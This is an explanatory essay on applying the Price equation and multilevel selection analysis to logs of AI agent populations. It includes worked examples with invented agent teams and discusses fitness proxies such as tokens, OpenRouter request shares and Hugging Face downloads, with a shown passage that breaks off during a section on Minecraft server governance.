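# Measuring fitness, inheritance and group membership in the logs of AI agent populations

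## The decomposition and the data it needs

The Price equation is a formula from evolutionary biology for the change in a population's average trait between two points in time. It splits that change into selection, which arises because some members leave more descendants than others, and transmission, which arises because descendants differ from their parents. George Price published it in 1970 and in 1972 extended it to populations that live in groups, splitting selection into a part between groups and a part within them. Biologists have used the extended form mainly to study cooperation, since a habit that helps the group but harms the individual can become rarer within every group without becoming rarer in the population as a whole.

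The formula doesn't refer to genes or reproduction. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) repeats one of Price's own illustrations, in which a shopper picks good apples from a grocer's stock. The stock is the old population and the basket is the new one. In Mann's example, three apples have quality scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.5. The shopper takes only the best apple, and her rough handling lowers every apple's score by 0.05. The basket's average is therefore 0.85, because selection added 0.4 and the handling, which counts as transmission, subtracted 0.05. Researchers have applied the same decomposition to cultural evolution and, more recently, to the training of AI models.

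The Price equation also seems to apply to populations of AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, reading files, calling tools and sending messages. Operators run many agents at once, often in teams, and launch more copies of some than of others. Suppose that agents which write notes for their teammates become more common over a month. Teams with note-writers may have won more of the work (selection between groups), note-writers may have done better than their own teammates (selection within groups), or agents may have picked up the habit after launch (transmission). To separate these explanations with the Price equation, an analyst needs each agent's fitness, parent and group, but agent logs have no columns with those names.

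### Layers of an agent and the contents of a log

An agent has at least four layers. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a saved version of them is a checkpoint. The system prompt contains the instructions an operator places before every conversation. The memory is what the agent saves in one session and reads in later ones, often as a plain text file. The running copy is one live instance, which starts, does some work and stops. Thousands of running copies can share the same weights but have different prompts and memories.

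Any layer can serve as the unit, meaning the thing that counts as one member of the population, and the population's history depends on which layer is chosen. For example, when an operator edits a system prompt shared by forty agents and restarts them, forty running copies end and forty new ones begin. The old prompt has one descendant, the edited prompt, while the forty memory files and the weights continue unchanged.

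Logs vary by operator, but a typical one has an entry for each step of a run, with the time, the session identifier, the model version, the model's input and output text, any tool call and its result, the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and an error code or final status. Where one agent launches another, the entry often includes the identifier of the launching run. Release records, if the operator keeps them, show when each version of a prompt went live. Logs usually lack much of what a biologist would want. Few record that one prompt began as an edited version of another, or why somebody launched three copies of one agent and none of another.

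### The equation for one population

Take a population of ancestors and give each one a trait score z. Let w be the number of descendants that an ancestor leaves, z′ the average trait of those descendants, and Δz the difference z′ − z. Write E for the average over all ancestors, and w̄ and z̄ for average fitness and average trait. Each ancestor contributes w members to the new population, with average trait z′, so the new population's average trait is E(wz′) divided by w̄. Therefore:

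w̄ × (new average) = E(wz′) = E(wz) + E(wΔz)

Subtract w̄z̄ from both sides. The left becomes w̄ times the change in the average, Δz̄. On the right, E(wz) − w̄z̄ is by definition the covariance of w and z, which is positive when ancestors with high trait scores tend to leave many descendants. The result is the Price equation:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The covariance is the selection term and E(wΔz) is the transmission term. Dividing both by w̄ puts them back in units of the trait.

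Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that every label in the definition of z′ refers to the ancestors. If a note-writing agent has a copy that stops writing notes, the copy still adds to the fitness of its note-writing parent, and the change in its behaviour is counted in Δz. Transmission covers every source of change that the selection term leaves out, not only faulty copying. Frank's examples include a lightning strike and the arrival of a new food.

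An individual can also be its own descendant. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) gives the example of train travellers who pass the habit on to others, in which a person who travelled by train before and still does counts as his own descendant. By the same convention, an agent that is still running a month later is one of its own descendants, which suits software that may run for weeks without a restart.

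### The two-level form

Now divide the ancestors into groups. Let Z be a group's average trait and W its average fitness. For groups of equal size, the covariance over the whole population splits exactly:

Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + average over groups of Cov(w, z) inside the group

To see why, add and subtract the average of WZ over groups. E(wz) − w̄z̄ then falls into E(WZ) − w̄z̄, which is the covariance of group averages, and the average of E(wz) − WZ, where E(wz) runs over one group's members. That is the covariance inside a group. Groups of unequal size need weights in proportion to their membership. Put the split into the Price equation and the two-level form follows:

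w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + average within-group Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The decomposition has a between-group term, a within-group term and a transmission term. Price derived it by applying his equation recursively. If we treat each group as a single member of a population of groups, its trait Z changes from one period to the next partly because some of its members reproduce more than others. The group-level transmission term therefore includes selection among individuals, and a second Price equation can separate that selection from transmission by individuals. The same expansion works for any number of levels, such as copies within teams and teams within companies.

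W here is the average number of descendant agents per member, so a team whose members all leave many copies has a high W even if no new team forms. Some biologists instead count how many new groups a group founds. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026), a review of 94 modelling studies of group selection, distinguishes these two approaches as multilevel selection I and II. The two-level equation above covers multilevel selection I, but multilevel selection II becomes relevant when an operator clones whole teams as templates.

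### The inputs

Markovitch, Witkowski and Virgo (2018), in *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level*, list four requirements: an ancestor population, a descendant population, the trait value of every member of both, and a map from each descendant to its ancestor. The two-level form also requires a group label.

| Input | Where an operator's records might hold it |
|---|---|
| Ancestor population | A list of the agents active in one period |
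| Descendant population | A list of the agents active in a later period |
| Trait score for each member | A measurement on the text or tool calls of each agent, taken the same way in both periods |
| Link from each descendant to its ancestor | The launching run's identifier, prompt version history, copied memory files |
| Group label | A team name, a shared workspace, a common customer |

The list omits fitness because an analyst can compute it from the links. An ancestor's fitness, w, is the number of descendants whose links lead back to it. An analyst who has no links and uses another logged quantity for w, such as tokens served, is using a fitness proxy.

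Markovitch and colleagues applied the two-level equation to a computer model of fatty molecules that gather into droplets, which grow and split. They treated the molecules as individuals and the droplets as groups. Molecules in the model don't give birth, so the researchers defined a newcomer's parent as the molecule that drew it into the droplet. The simulation saved this link for every molecule, which made parentage easier to record than it would be for an operator of agents. The system also has no natural generation length, so they suggested using the time it takes to double in mass. Studying agent populations requires a similar choice. A month between the two lists is a convention, and a short-lived agent may start, launch successors and stop without appearing in either.

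According to *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2023), the standard form of the Price equation requires every member of the descendant set to connect to exactly one member of the ancestor set. Extensions relax this rule for descendants with several parents or none. Only the ancestors need group labels because, as Frank notes, the descendants of a group do not have to form a group themselves.

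### Eight agents in two teams

In an invented example, two teams have four agents each. The trait is whether an agent writes notes for its teammates, scored 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. An agent's fitness is the number of copies of it that the operator deploys in the next month.

| Agent | Writes notes (z) | Copies next month (w) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 2 |
| A2 | 1 | 2 |
| A3 | 1 | 2 |
| A4 | 0 | 3 |
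| B1 | 1 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 1 |
| B3 | 0 | 1 |
| B4 | 0 | 1 |

Half of the agents write notes, so z̄ is 0.5. Twelve copies come from eight agents, so w̄ is 1.5. Team A has Z = 0.75 and W = 2.25; team B has Z = 0.25 and W = 0.75. Each team's Z is 0.25 from the average and its W is 0.75 from the average in the same direction, so Cov(W, Z) is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Dividing this by w̄ gives a between-team term of +0.125.

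Inside team A, the average of w times z is 6/4 = 1.5, and W times Z is 1.6875, so the covariance is −0.1875. Inside team B, the average of w times z is 0 and W times Z is 0.1875, so the covariance is again −0.1875. Dividing this by the mean fitness of 1.5 gives a within-team term of −0.125.

Every copy keeps its parent's habit, so the transmission term is zero. The total change is also zero, and a direct count confirms this, since six of the twelve copies are note-writers. Yet the share of note-writers fell in both teams, from 3/4 to 2/3 among team A's descendants and from 1/4 to zero among team B's. The overall share held steady only because team A, where note-writers were common, grew from half of the population to three quarters.

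The transmission term becomes nonzero if one of A4's three copies starts to write notes. A4 scored 0 but its descendants now average 1/3, so the term is (3 × 1/3)/8 = 0.125, or +0.083 after division by 1.5. Seven of the twelve copies now write notes, and the average has risen from 0.5 to 0.583.

Even in this small example, there is more than one exact way to split the change into selection and transmission. Frank derived an alternative in which the selection term uses the descendants' traits and the transmission term is the plain average of Δz, not weighted by fitness. The philosopher Samir Okasha, whose *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* is a standard work on the subject, prefers it because it keeps fitness out of the transmission term. Frank sees drawbacks in both forms. The plain average would count sick animals that never breed as if they had bred, though they pass their defects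 to no offspring. In a log, the alternative has a more basic problem, because B1 left no copies and so has no Δz. The standard form multiplies the missing value by a fitness of zero, so it has no effect, but the alternative needs an invented value. If we suppose that B1's copies would have kept writing notes, the alternative splits the change of 0.083 into 0.042 of selection and 0.042 of transmission. The standard form gives 0 and 0.083.

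### Contextual analysis of the same agents

Contextual analysis starts from a regression. The analyst explains each agent's fitness by its own trait and its group's average trait together:

w = a + b₁z + b₂Z + error

Here b₁ measures how fitness varies with an agent's own trait among agents whose groups have the same average, and b₂ how it varies with the group's average among agents with the same trait. Heisler and Damuth brought the term and the method into evolutionary biology in 1987. Frank (1997), in *The Price Equation, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem, Kin Selection, and Causal Analysis*, sets it in a wider scheme, in which the analyst may regress fitness on any predictors at all, from alleles to group properties to cultural beliefs, and then put the fitted equation into the selection term. With z and Z as predictors the selection term becomes:

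Cov(w, z) = b₁Var(z) + b₂Var(Z)

The variance of Z appears in the second part because the covariance of an agent's trait with its group's average equals the variance of the group averages.

The regression w = −z + 4Z fits all eight agents exactly. A note-writer in team A gets −1 + 3 = 2 copies and A4 gets 3, while B1 gets −1 + 1 = 0 and its teammates get 1. The variance of z is 0.25 and the variance of Z is 0.0625, so the individual effect is −1 × 0.25/1.5 = −0.167 and the team effect is 4 × 0.0625/1.5 = +0.167. These effects cancel, as their counterparts in the Price equation do, but each is a third larger in magnitude.

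### Why the two methods disagree

The gap arises because the Price equation and contextual analysis assign b₁Var(Z) to different effects. Averaging the regression over a team gives W = a + (b₁ + b₂)Z, so the Price between-group term is (b₁ + b₂)Var(Z). This term includes the individual effect b₁ wherever teams differ in how many members have the trait. Contextual analysis counts that portion, b₁Var(Z), as part of the individual effect. Here it is −0.0625, or −0.042 after division, which accounts for the difference between 0.125 and 0.167.

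Two altered sets of copy counts show how far this can go, with the traits, the teams and the total of twelve copies unchanged.

| Copies for A1–A4 and B1–B4 | Price: between, within | Contextual: team, individual | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 3 and 0, 1, 1, 1 | +0.125, −0.125 | +0.167, −0.167 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 1 and 2, 1, 1, 1 | +0.042, +0.125 | 0, +0.167 | +0.167 |
| 2, 2, 2, 0 and 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0, +0.25 | −0.083, +0.333 | +0.25 |

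In the middle row, every note-writer gets two copies and every other agent gets one, whatever their team. The Price between-team term is still positive, but only because team A has more note-writers. Biologists call this a cross-level by-product. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, a study of aggressive mating, uses contextual analysis for this reason. It counts group selection as present only if the average aggression of a male's local pool explains part of his fitness beyond what his own aggression explains.

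In the bottom row, contextual analysis is the method that gives the odd result. The operator gives each team exactly six copies to divide among its members, so teams A and B do equally well and the Price between-team term is zero, as expected. Contextual analysis nevertheless produces a negative team effect, because a note-writer among many note-writers gets two copies while the lone note-writer in team B gets three. Biologists call a fixed quota per group soft selection. Bourrat (2016) reports in *Generalizing Contextual Analysis* that Okasha judged contextual analysis the better guide to causes in general but preferred the Price approach for soft selection. Bourrat argues that the reasons for this exception are flawed.

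The neighbour approach, one of four methods compared in Lehtonen's *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, gives a third answer. It replaces the team average with X, the average of an agent's teammates. On the original copy counts, w = 3X fits all eight agents exactly. A1 has two note-writers among its three teammates and gets two copies, A4 has three and gets three, and B1 has none and gets none. On this account, an agent's own notes have no effect on its own copies. Note-writers get fewer copies than teammates who don't write notes only because each has one fewer note-writer among its teammates. The term for an agent's own notes is therefore zero, and the term for its teammates' notes is also zero because X and z happen to be uncorrelated across the eight agents.

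So the same log supports +0.125 and −0.125, or +0.167 and −0.167, or 0 and 0, with a perfect fit each time. The regressions w = −z + 4Z and w = 3X are the same rule written in two ways. As an agent's own trait varies, the first holds the team's average fixed, which forces some teammate to change in the opposite direction, while the second holds the teammates' behaviour fixed.

Rescaling the variables can change the answer even when the analyst uses the same named method. Writing the fitted rule as w = −(z − Z) + 3Z makes the individual trait an agent's distance from its team's average. The two effects are then −0.125 and +0.125, which equal the Price terms. *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild*, which draws on 19 years of observations, warns that contextual analysis is sensitive to the scale of standardisation. The study standardises individual measures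 within each social group and year, and group measures across all groups and years, on the ground that the scale should follow the ecological process that generates selection.

### From a split to a cause

Thies (2022), in *Causal models of multilevel selection*, traces the stalemate between the Price approach and contextual analysis to treating both as correlational tools. Used that way, both are valid, and we cannot decide between them by collecting more of the same data. He proposes to read each as a hypothesis about the process that produced the data. The hypotheses differ in what he calls the arena of selection. Under the Price approach, an individual competes with the other members of its own group, in conditions that the group creates. Under contextual analysis, individuals are selected across the whole population regardless of group boundaries, and groups are selected too. Thies developed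 the argument with Richard Watson in *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* (2021).

One of Thies's illustrations is the water strider, an insect that lives in patches on ponds and streams. An aggressive male gets more matings than his rivals, but females leave patches where males harass them, so a patch full of aggressive males has fewer females for every male there. Both effects are real, and an ecologist could in principle intervene on either. Thies concludes that only such interventions, or prior knowledge of the process, can establish which decomposition fits a given system.

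For the eight agents, the corresponding question is how the copies were allocated. Team A may have a budget of nine copies that its members divide, or each agent may earn its copies separately through its own results. The copy counts are the same in both cases. An operator could find out which is true by withdrawing A4 from consideration and checking whether its three copies pass to its teammates, or by looking up the deployment policy, if there is a written one.

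Many specialists are now similarly cautious. Martins and Nomura found that 68 of their 94 studies discussed whether rival formulations of social evolution are equivalent. Twelve accepted equivalence without reservation, three rejected it, and 53 took a qualified position. One author did all the coding, so the exact counts may be slightly off. In their view, a between-group term represents selection on groups in some causal structures but mixes in selection on individuals in others, so the algebra alone cannot show the level at which selection acts. Some modellers avoid the question. *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*, a simulation study of altruism, uses several decompositions as descriptive statistics, each with a definite meaning, and takes no position on which one captures group selection.

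### Traits that are categories

Many properties of an agent are categories with no natural numeric value, such as the model it runs on, the tool it chooses and the way it hands over work. Suppose that A1 to A3 and B1 hand over by written notes, A4 by direct message, and B2 to B4 not at all. If an analyst codes notes as 0, messages as 1 and no handover as 2, the average falls from 0.875 to 0.75. If the analyst swaps the codes for messages and no handover, the average rises from 0.625 to 0.75, so the direction of selection depends on arbitrary numbering.

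Mann solves this by giving each agent a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position for its category. The average of these lists over a population is the share of agents in each category, and the Price equation still holds, with a list of shares on the left. The example starts with shares of 0.5 for notes, 0.125 for messages and 0.375 for nothing, and ends at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Every copy keeps its parent's habit, so selection accounts for the whole change, which is 0 for notes, +0.125 for messages and −0.125 for nothing.

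The two-level version needs only shares. The between-group term multiplies each group's mix of categories by the change in that group's share of the population. The within-group term weights the change in each group's mix through selection by the group's new share. Team A's share rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the two terms for notes are +0.125 and −0.125, the same as before. Mann concedes that his method is closely related to an older workaround, which uses a yes-or-no variable and a separate Price equation for each category. The advantage he claims is that his method uses a single equation for the whole distribution, which can detect selection even when no average changes.

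### What an identity leaves open

Critics of the Price equation emphasize that it is always true. Nowak and Highfield call it the equivalent of a tautology, and van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice always to score one goal more than the opponent. In a 2012 paper answering these critics, Frank accepts the word "tautology", which he had used himself. He replies that much of mathematics consists of writing one quantity in two ways, and that a rewriting is useful if it makes a structure visible. The covariance form does this in the example, where it shows two opposed changes behind an unchanged average, but it cannot show whether the data entered into it are accurate.

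The equation balances even when the fitness values are meaningless. If each agent's fitness is the digit in its name, 1 to 4 in both team A and team B, then both teams have mean fitness W = 2.5 and the between-team term is zero. The within-team term is −0.15, which looks like selection against note-writers inside teams but comes only from how the agents were named. The choice of groups is just as unconstrained. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, observes that the theory works for practically any grouping, even if the groups lack clear boundaries, don't persist or have members that don't interact. He adds that most possible groupings have no biological meaning.

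The terms also describe only one step. An analyst of logs calculates fitness values from two populations and the links between them, so those values record what has already happened. A forecast needs a further assumption about how fitness will arise next time. If, for instance, w = −z + 4Z continues to hold and copies stay in their parents' teams, Team B, which has no note-writers left, gets no copies in the following month, and the overall share of note-writers rises from 0.5 to 0.556. Only one team then remains, so selection between teams can no longer offset the loss within it, and a month later the share drops to 0.407. An analyst could not have predicted the rise or the drop from the first month's change alone, which was zero.

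Some bad inputs can be caught by comparing the next population they imply with the actual one. For example, the digits in the agents' names imply a next population of twenty copies in which 35% write notes, but 50% of the copies in the actual next month do. An analyst who instead calculates transmission as whatever remains after selection will record it as +0.15 and miss the mistake. The comparison is less useful for choosing among copies, sessions and tokens, because each defines its own next population with its own average, and the equation balances for all of them.

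## Deployment share as fitness

Deployment share is a model's or agent's fraction of all use in a period. It is the easiest fitness proxy to obtain, because operators can usually count how much each agent is used even when they cannot trace which agents descend from which. For models sold by rival companies, it is often the only proxy available, since outsiders cannot see how many copies a company runs. The meaning of the share depends on the unit of use.

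### What each measure counts

| Measure | What counts as one descendant | What can inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Running copies | A live instance of the agent | Many short launches |
| Tokens served | One token read or written | Long inputs, wordy outputs |
| Sessions | One conversation or task | Splitting a task into several sessions |
| Distinct users | One person or account | One person with several accounts |
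| Downloads | One request for a model's files | Scripts that fetch the same files again |

Among running copies, tokens, sessions, users and downloads, only running copies are agents with a trait that an analyst could score directly. The analyst gives each of the other units the trait score of the agent that served it.

The number of copies of an agent depends on whether we count launches or copies running at a given time. Suppose an operator launches one agent a hundred times a day for six minutes each time, and another once a day for a full day. By launches, the first agent is a hundred times as fit. At a random moment, however, an average of about 0.4 copies of the first agent and one copy of the second are running.

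Token counts measure work more closely, but the trait under study can change them directly. An agent that writes notes uses tokens to write them, and its teammates use more to read them. Agents also commonly resend the whole record of a task to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a ten-step task processes 55,000 input tokens and a twenty-step task 210,000. An agent that takes twice as many steps to do the same job looks almost four times as fit.

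Counting distinct users comes closest to measuring what a company means by popularity, but it breaks the standard Price equation's rule that each descendant has one ancestor. Someone who uses two models in the same month counts as a user of both. The analyst has to divide that person between them, perhaps by sessions, and so still has to choose a measure of usage.

### Growing use and falling share

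*The signs of change in economic evolution* (Andersen and Holm, 2014) defines a firm's absolute fitness as its size at a second census divided by its size at the first. The firm's relative fitness is its absolute fitness divided by the population average, which equals its new market share divided by its old one.

When a market grows, a model's absolute fitness can be above 1 while its relative fitness is below 1. If a model goes from 10 copies to 30 while the total for all models goes from 100 to 600, its absolute fitness is 3, but its share falls from 10% to 5%, so its relative fitness is 0.5. The Price equation, once divided through by average fitness, depends only on relative fitness. That suits a question about the average agent, but not an operator who worries about how many agents ignore instructions, because that number can triple while their share halves.

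A mild case appears in the traffic of OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to hundreds of models from different companies. In the week beginning 19 October 2026, requests for Mistral's models rose by 4%, while requests across all the developers for which OpenRouter gives a weekly change rose by about 8%. Mistral's absolute fitness was therefore 1.04 and its relative fitness about 0.96.

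The choice of unit matters as much as the choice between absolute and relative measures. In one week of the same month, tokens served by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell by 41%, while tokens served by an update dated 17 October rose by 382%. The older version was in steep decline if each dated version is a separate unit, but the combined total for the two rose by about 43%, from roughly 37 trillion tokens to 53 trillion.

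### The eight agents counted in tokens

In the example of two teams, team A's agents left nine copies and team B's left three. Suppose each copy descended from team A handles 10 million tokens a month and each copy descended from team B handles 40 million. Fitness, in millions of tokens a month, is 20 for A1 to A3, 30 for A4, 0 for B1 and 40 for B2 to B4. The total is 210 million and the average is 26.25 million.

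Team B now has the higher average fitness, 30 against 22.5. Cov(W, Z) is −0.9375, and dividing it by the mean fitness of 26.25 gives a between-team term of −0.036, compared with +0.125 when fitness was measured in copies. The covariances within the two teams are −1.875 and −7.5. Their average is −4.69, which gives a within-team term of −0.179 and a total of −0.214. A direct count agrees, since note-writers are half of the agents but handle 60 million of the 210 million tokens, or 28.6%.

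Selection between teams now appears to work against note-writing, although no agent behaved differently and no copy count changed. Contextual analysis of the same token figures gives a team effect of the opposite sign, +0.024, and an individual effect of −0.238. Its regression no longer fits exactly because it uses one slope for both teams, while writing notes is associated with 10 million fewer tokens in team A and 40 million fewer in team B.

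The calculation counts each of the eight original agents once but counts their descendants by tokens, which implicitly assumes that all eight handled the same number of tokens in the first month. If they did, team B's work grew faster. But team B may always have had the heavier job. If its four agents each handled 40 million tokens in the first month and team A's four each handled 10 million, team A grew from 40 million to 90 million tokens while team B shrank from 160 million to 120 million.

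Andersen and Holm's definitions correct for this by weighting every ancestor by its size at the first census. Note-writers then start with 35% of the tokens instead of 50%, and the between-team term is positive again.

| What the analyst counts | Between teams | Within teams | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | +0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |
| Tokens, with all eight agents equally busy at first | −0.036 | −0.179 | −0.214 |
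| Tokens, with team B four times as busy from the start | +0.114 | −0.179 | −0.064 |

An analyst who counts by tokens therefore needs token counts for both months. If the analyst combines a list of agents from the first month with token counts from the second, the equation will still balance but can give the wrong sign.

### Token shares on a routing service

The largest public source on token use is OpenRouter's log. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens from it, mostly from the 13 months to November 2025. Each entry records the time, the model, the company that ran it, the token counts, and details such as whether the user cancelled the request or the model called a tool. The researchers never saw the text of prompts or responses, so they identified topics from labels that an automatic classifier had given to about 0.25% of them.

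Records like these can be used to measure fitness, but they omit most traits, such as whether an agent writes notes. They can still be used in a Price equation for fixed properties of a model, such as whether its developer has published the weights. If open-weight models score 1 and all others 0, the token-weighted average is open-weight models' share of tokens, which reached about a third by late 2025. The transmission term is practically zero because a model rarely changes category, so the rise must come from older open models gaining share or from new ones entering. Aubakirova and colleagues found that use of open models rose sharply around major releases and stayed up afterwards, which suggests that new models account for much of the rise.

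Tokens are also an unstable unit for measuring share, because the number per request changes over time. Over the period studied, the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, and the average response from about 150 to 400. Most of the growth came from programming, where requests routinely contain over 20,000 input tokens. A model that programmers adopt can therefore gain token share while its share of requests falls.

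OpenRouter's rankings from late October 2026 show how much request counts and token counts can differ as measures. Among requests that the service files under a 10K context length, the named model with the most requests was typesafe's jev-1.13, with 603 million in a week. It was not among the ten models with the most tokens in nearly the same seven days. OpenRouter warns that its rankings don't measure users or spending, and that models differ in how wordy they are and how they split text into tokens.

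The log also has gaps that are not random. OpenRouter leaves out requests that users keep private. It also has no record of models that people run on their own machines, and Aubakirova and colleagues point out that people do this most often with small models. They found that small models were losing share on the platform, but total use of small models may have grown. Free offers distort the shares as well. The fourth most used model in the October week was a free variant of MiniMax M3.1 Flash, whose use had risen more than tenfold from the week before. The 2025 study left xAI out of one comparison because the company had given its model away for a time. Providers also set prices, choose defaults and retire models, and the effects of these decisions can look like selection for whatever traits the favoured model has.

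The AI laboratories hold much larger logs of their own services. Aubakirova and colleagues name two publications based on these logs as inspirations, Anthropic's analyses of Claude's use and OpenAI's report *How People Use ChatGPT*. Each laboratory sees traffic only to its own products, so its report can describe how use shifts among those products or among tasks, but not their share of the whole market. Combining reports from several laboratories would require them to use the same unit, whether messages, users or tokens.

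### Downloads

For open-weight models, the usual public measure is the download count on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, a model may consist of many files, so the site counts requests for one designated file, by default a small settings file called config.json. Any request for that file adds one to the count, even a HEAD request, which asks for information about the file without fetching it.

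This rule can undercount or overcount downloads. According to a reply in the user forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, a person who fetches only the weights may not be counted. For models in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, every file counts, so someone who fetches three compressed versions adds three downloads. For datasets, by contrast, Hugging Face counts everything one internet address downloads within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. Publishers on a paid plan can use Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* to see a breakdown of downloads for each of their own models, but not for other publishers' models.

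A download is also weak evidence of use. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the open-model ecosystem, notes that automated software tests and bots inflate the totals, particularly for small models, while a company that downloads a model once may serve it to a very large number of people. Download counts also don't record when somebody stops using a model, so a fitness estimate based on them leaves out deaths. *The ATOM Report* nevertheless finds that all the usage data it could obtain correlate strongly with downloads and show similar trends. This supports using downloads to follow large families of models, but it is weaker support for comparing two small ones.

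To reduce noise in download counts, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts one download per user per day, drops models with fewer than 200 total downloads, and counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. Each step also changes what fitness means. Hugging Face (2026) reports in its spring review that about half of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads, so a 200-download minimum would exclude roughly the half of the population with the lowest fitness, where selection against a trait would be easiest to see. The one-year limit gives a two-year-old model zero fitness even if people still download it.

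At the other extreme, the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what popular Hugging Face models have in common, tested whether such heavily downloaded models drove its results. Removing them reduced the number of features significantly related to downloads from 28 to 27, and the features that best predicted popularity stayed almost the same. A Price equation would be more sensitive to these models, because the traits of 200 models would carry nearly half the weight in the new average.

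All-time download totals sometimes fall. In the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a developer estimated daily downloads by subtracting each day's all-time total from the next day's and got negative numbers for several models. An analyst who used these differences in the Price equation would be assigning some models negative numbers of descendants.

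### How economists split productivity growth

Economists have worked through a very similar problem with factories. An industry can become more productive because its plants improve, because better plants take market share from worse ones, or because new plants replace old ones. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, wrote the change as a sum of five terms. Let p be a plant's productivity, s its share of the industry and P the industry's average, with 0 for the first year and 1 for the last:

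ΔP = Σ s₀Δp + Σ (p₀ − P₀)Δs + Σ ΔpΔs + Σ s₁(p₁ − P₀) − Σ s₀(p₀ − P₀)

The first three sums cover plants that exist in both years. They are the within term (plants improve, weighted by their old shares), the between term (share shifts towards plants that started above average) and the cross term (plants that improve also gain share). The fourth sum covers entrants and the fifth covers plants that closed.

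Andersen and Holm point out that such decompositions are mathematically equivalent to Price's, and quote the economist Stan Metcalfe's remark that his colleagues had been "using the Price equation without realising it". If there are no entrants and relative fitness is s₁/s₀, the covariance of fitness and productivity is the between term plus the exit term, with a closed plant treated as an ancestor with no descendants. The transmission term is Σ s₁Δp, which is the within term plus the cross term.

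The word "within" can be misleading here because economists use it for change inside a single plant, which Price would call transmission, not selection inside a group. If the plants are teams of agents, the economists' within term, like Price's transmission term for groups, combines changes in agents' habits with shifts of work between teammates.

Foster and colleagues applied the formula to census data on American manufacturing from 1977 to 1987. They measured output per hour worked and computed each plant's share once from its output and once from its hours. The table gives each term as a fraction of total growth, with entry and exit combined.

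| Shares based on | Within | Between | Cross | Net entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.45 | −0.13 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Hours worked | 0.77 | +0.08 | −0.14 | 0.29 |

The sign of the between term depends on the choice of weight, as it did for the eight agents. Hours worked are like copies, which measure how many units are employed, and output is like tokens, which measure how much those units produce.

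Part of the gap may come from errors in the data. If a census overstates a plant's hours in one year, the plant looks both larger and less productive that year, which creates a spurious negative cross term. Weighting by output has the reverse effect. An analyst who scores agents by errors per thousand tokens and also measures their fitness in tokens would have the same problem. Foster and colleagues therefore tried a version that averages each plant's share over the two years, which absorbs the cross term into the other terms. The between term is then 0.06 with output weights and 0.00 with hours weights.

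Some of the disagreement was real, so they did not conclude that the averaged version was better. The average American steelworker's plant shrank from 7,000 workers to 4,000 in the early 1980s, while the mills became much more productive. Hours fell where productivity rose, and the averaged version hides this. A team of agents that halved its number of copies and gave each remaining copy more work would produce the same pattern.

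### Entrants and exits

The one-ancestor rule also excludes entrants, the members of the new population with no parent in the old one. Andersen and Holm add a separate entry effect for firms that come from outside and, for symmetry, an exit effect. In the copy-count example, B1 is the only exit, and it contributes −0.0625 to the share of note-writers, while the agents that left copies contribute +0.0625. For a merger, Andersen and Holm suggest dividing the new firm between its predecessors in proportion to their original sizes.

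Entrants matter more when the two censuses are further apart. In the studies that Foster and colleagues compared, plants opened within the past year held 1% of American manufacturing employment, and plants opened within the past ten years held 26%. Models turn over much faster. Of the ten models with the most tokens on OpenRouter in the thirty days to late October 2026, two had not existed in the previous thirty days, and these two served 15% of the ten models' tokens. Asturias, Hur and colleagues (2015) found in *Firm Entry and Exit and Aggregate Growth*, using data from Chile and Korea, that entry and exit account for a larger share of productivity growth when the economy grows quickly. If the same holds for AI models, a calculation limited to models present in both months will leave out much of the change.

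The main criticism of the formula concerns its entry term. Foster and colleagues compare an entrant in the final year with the industry average in the first year, so the entrant gets credit for progress that everyone made. Suppose all existing models improve from 50 to 60 on some trait, while a new model that also scores 60 takes 20% of use. The average rises by 10. The formula assigns +10 to the within term, −2 to the cross term and +2 to entry, although the new model scores the same as the others. Its contribution would be zero if it were compared with the existing models' current score.

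*Dynamic Olley-Pakes Productivity Decomposition with Entry and Exit* argues that such biases are large in practice. In Slovenian manufacturing data, they amounted to as much as 10 percentage points of productivity growth over the five years from 1995 to 2000. Shifts of market share among surviving firms also mattered much more than other methods had suggested. An analyst of AI models would face the same bias whenever existing models improve through updates while new ones arrive.

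Selection terms in productivity studies are often small. Andersen and Holm contrast this with biology, where changes within a lineage are usually many times smaller than the effect of selection. They suggest that the difference arises partly because the studies treat whole firms as the units, although individual routines are what spread. Operators of agents can likewise choose whole teams or single prompts as the units.

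### Rules on Minecraft servers

In *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drives of the institutional evolution*, Zhong, Frey and Hilbert (2022) applied the Price equation to logs of online communities. They collected data between November 2014 and November 2016 on 370,000 servers for Minecraft, a video game in which anyone can run a server for other players. Administrators govern their servers by installing plugins, small programs that enforce rules. The researchers sorted governance plugins into four types: administration, information, communication and economy.

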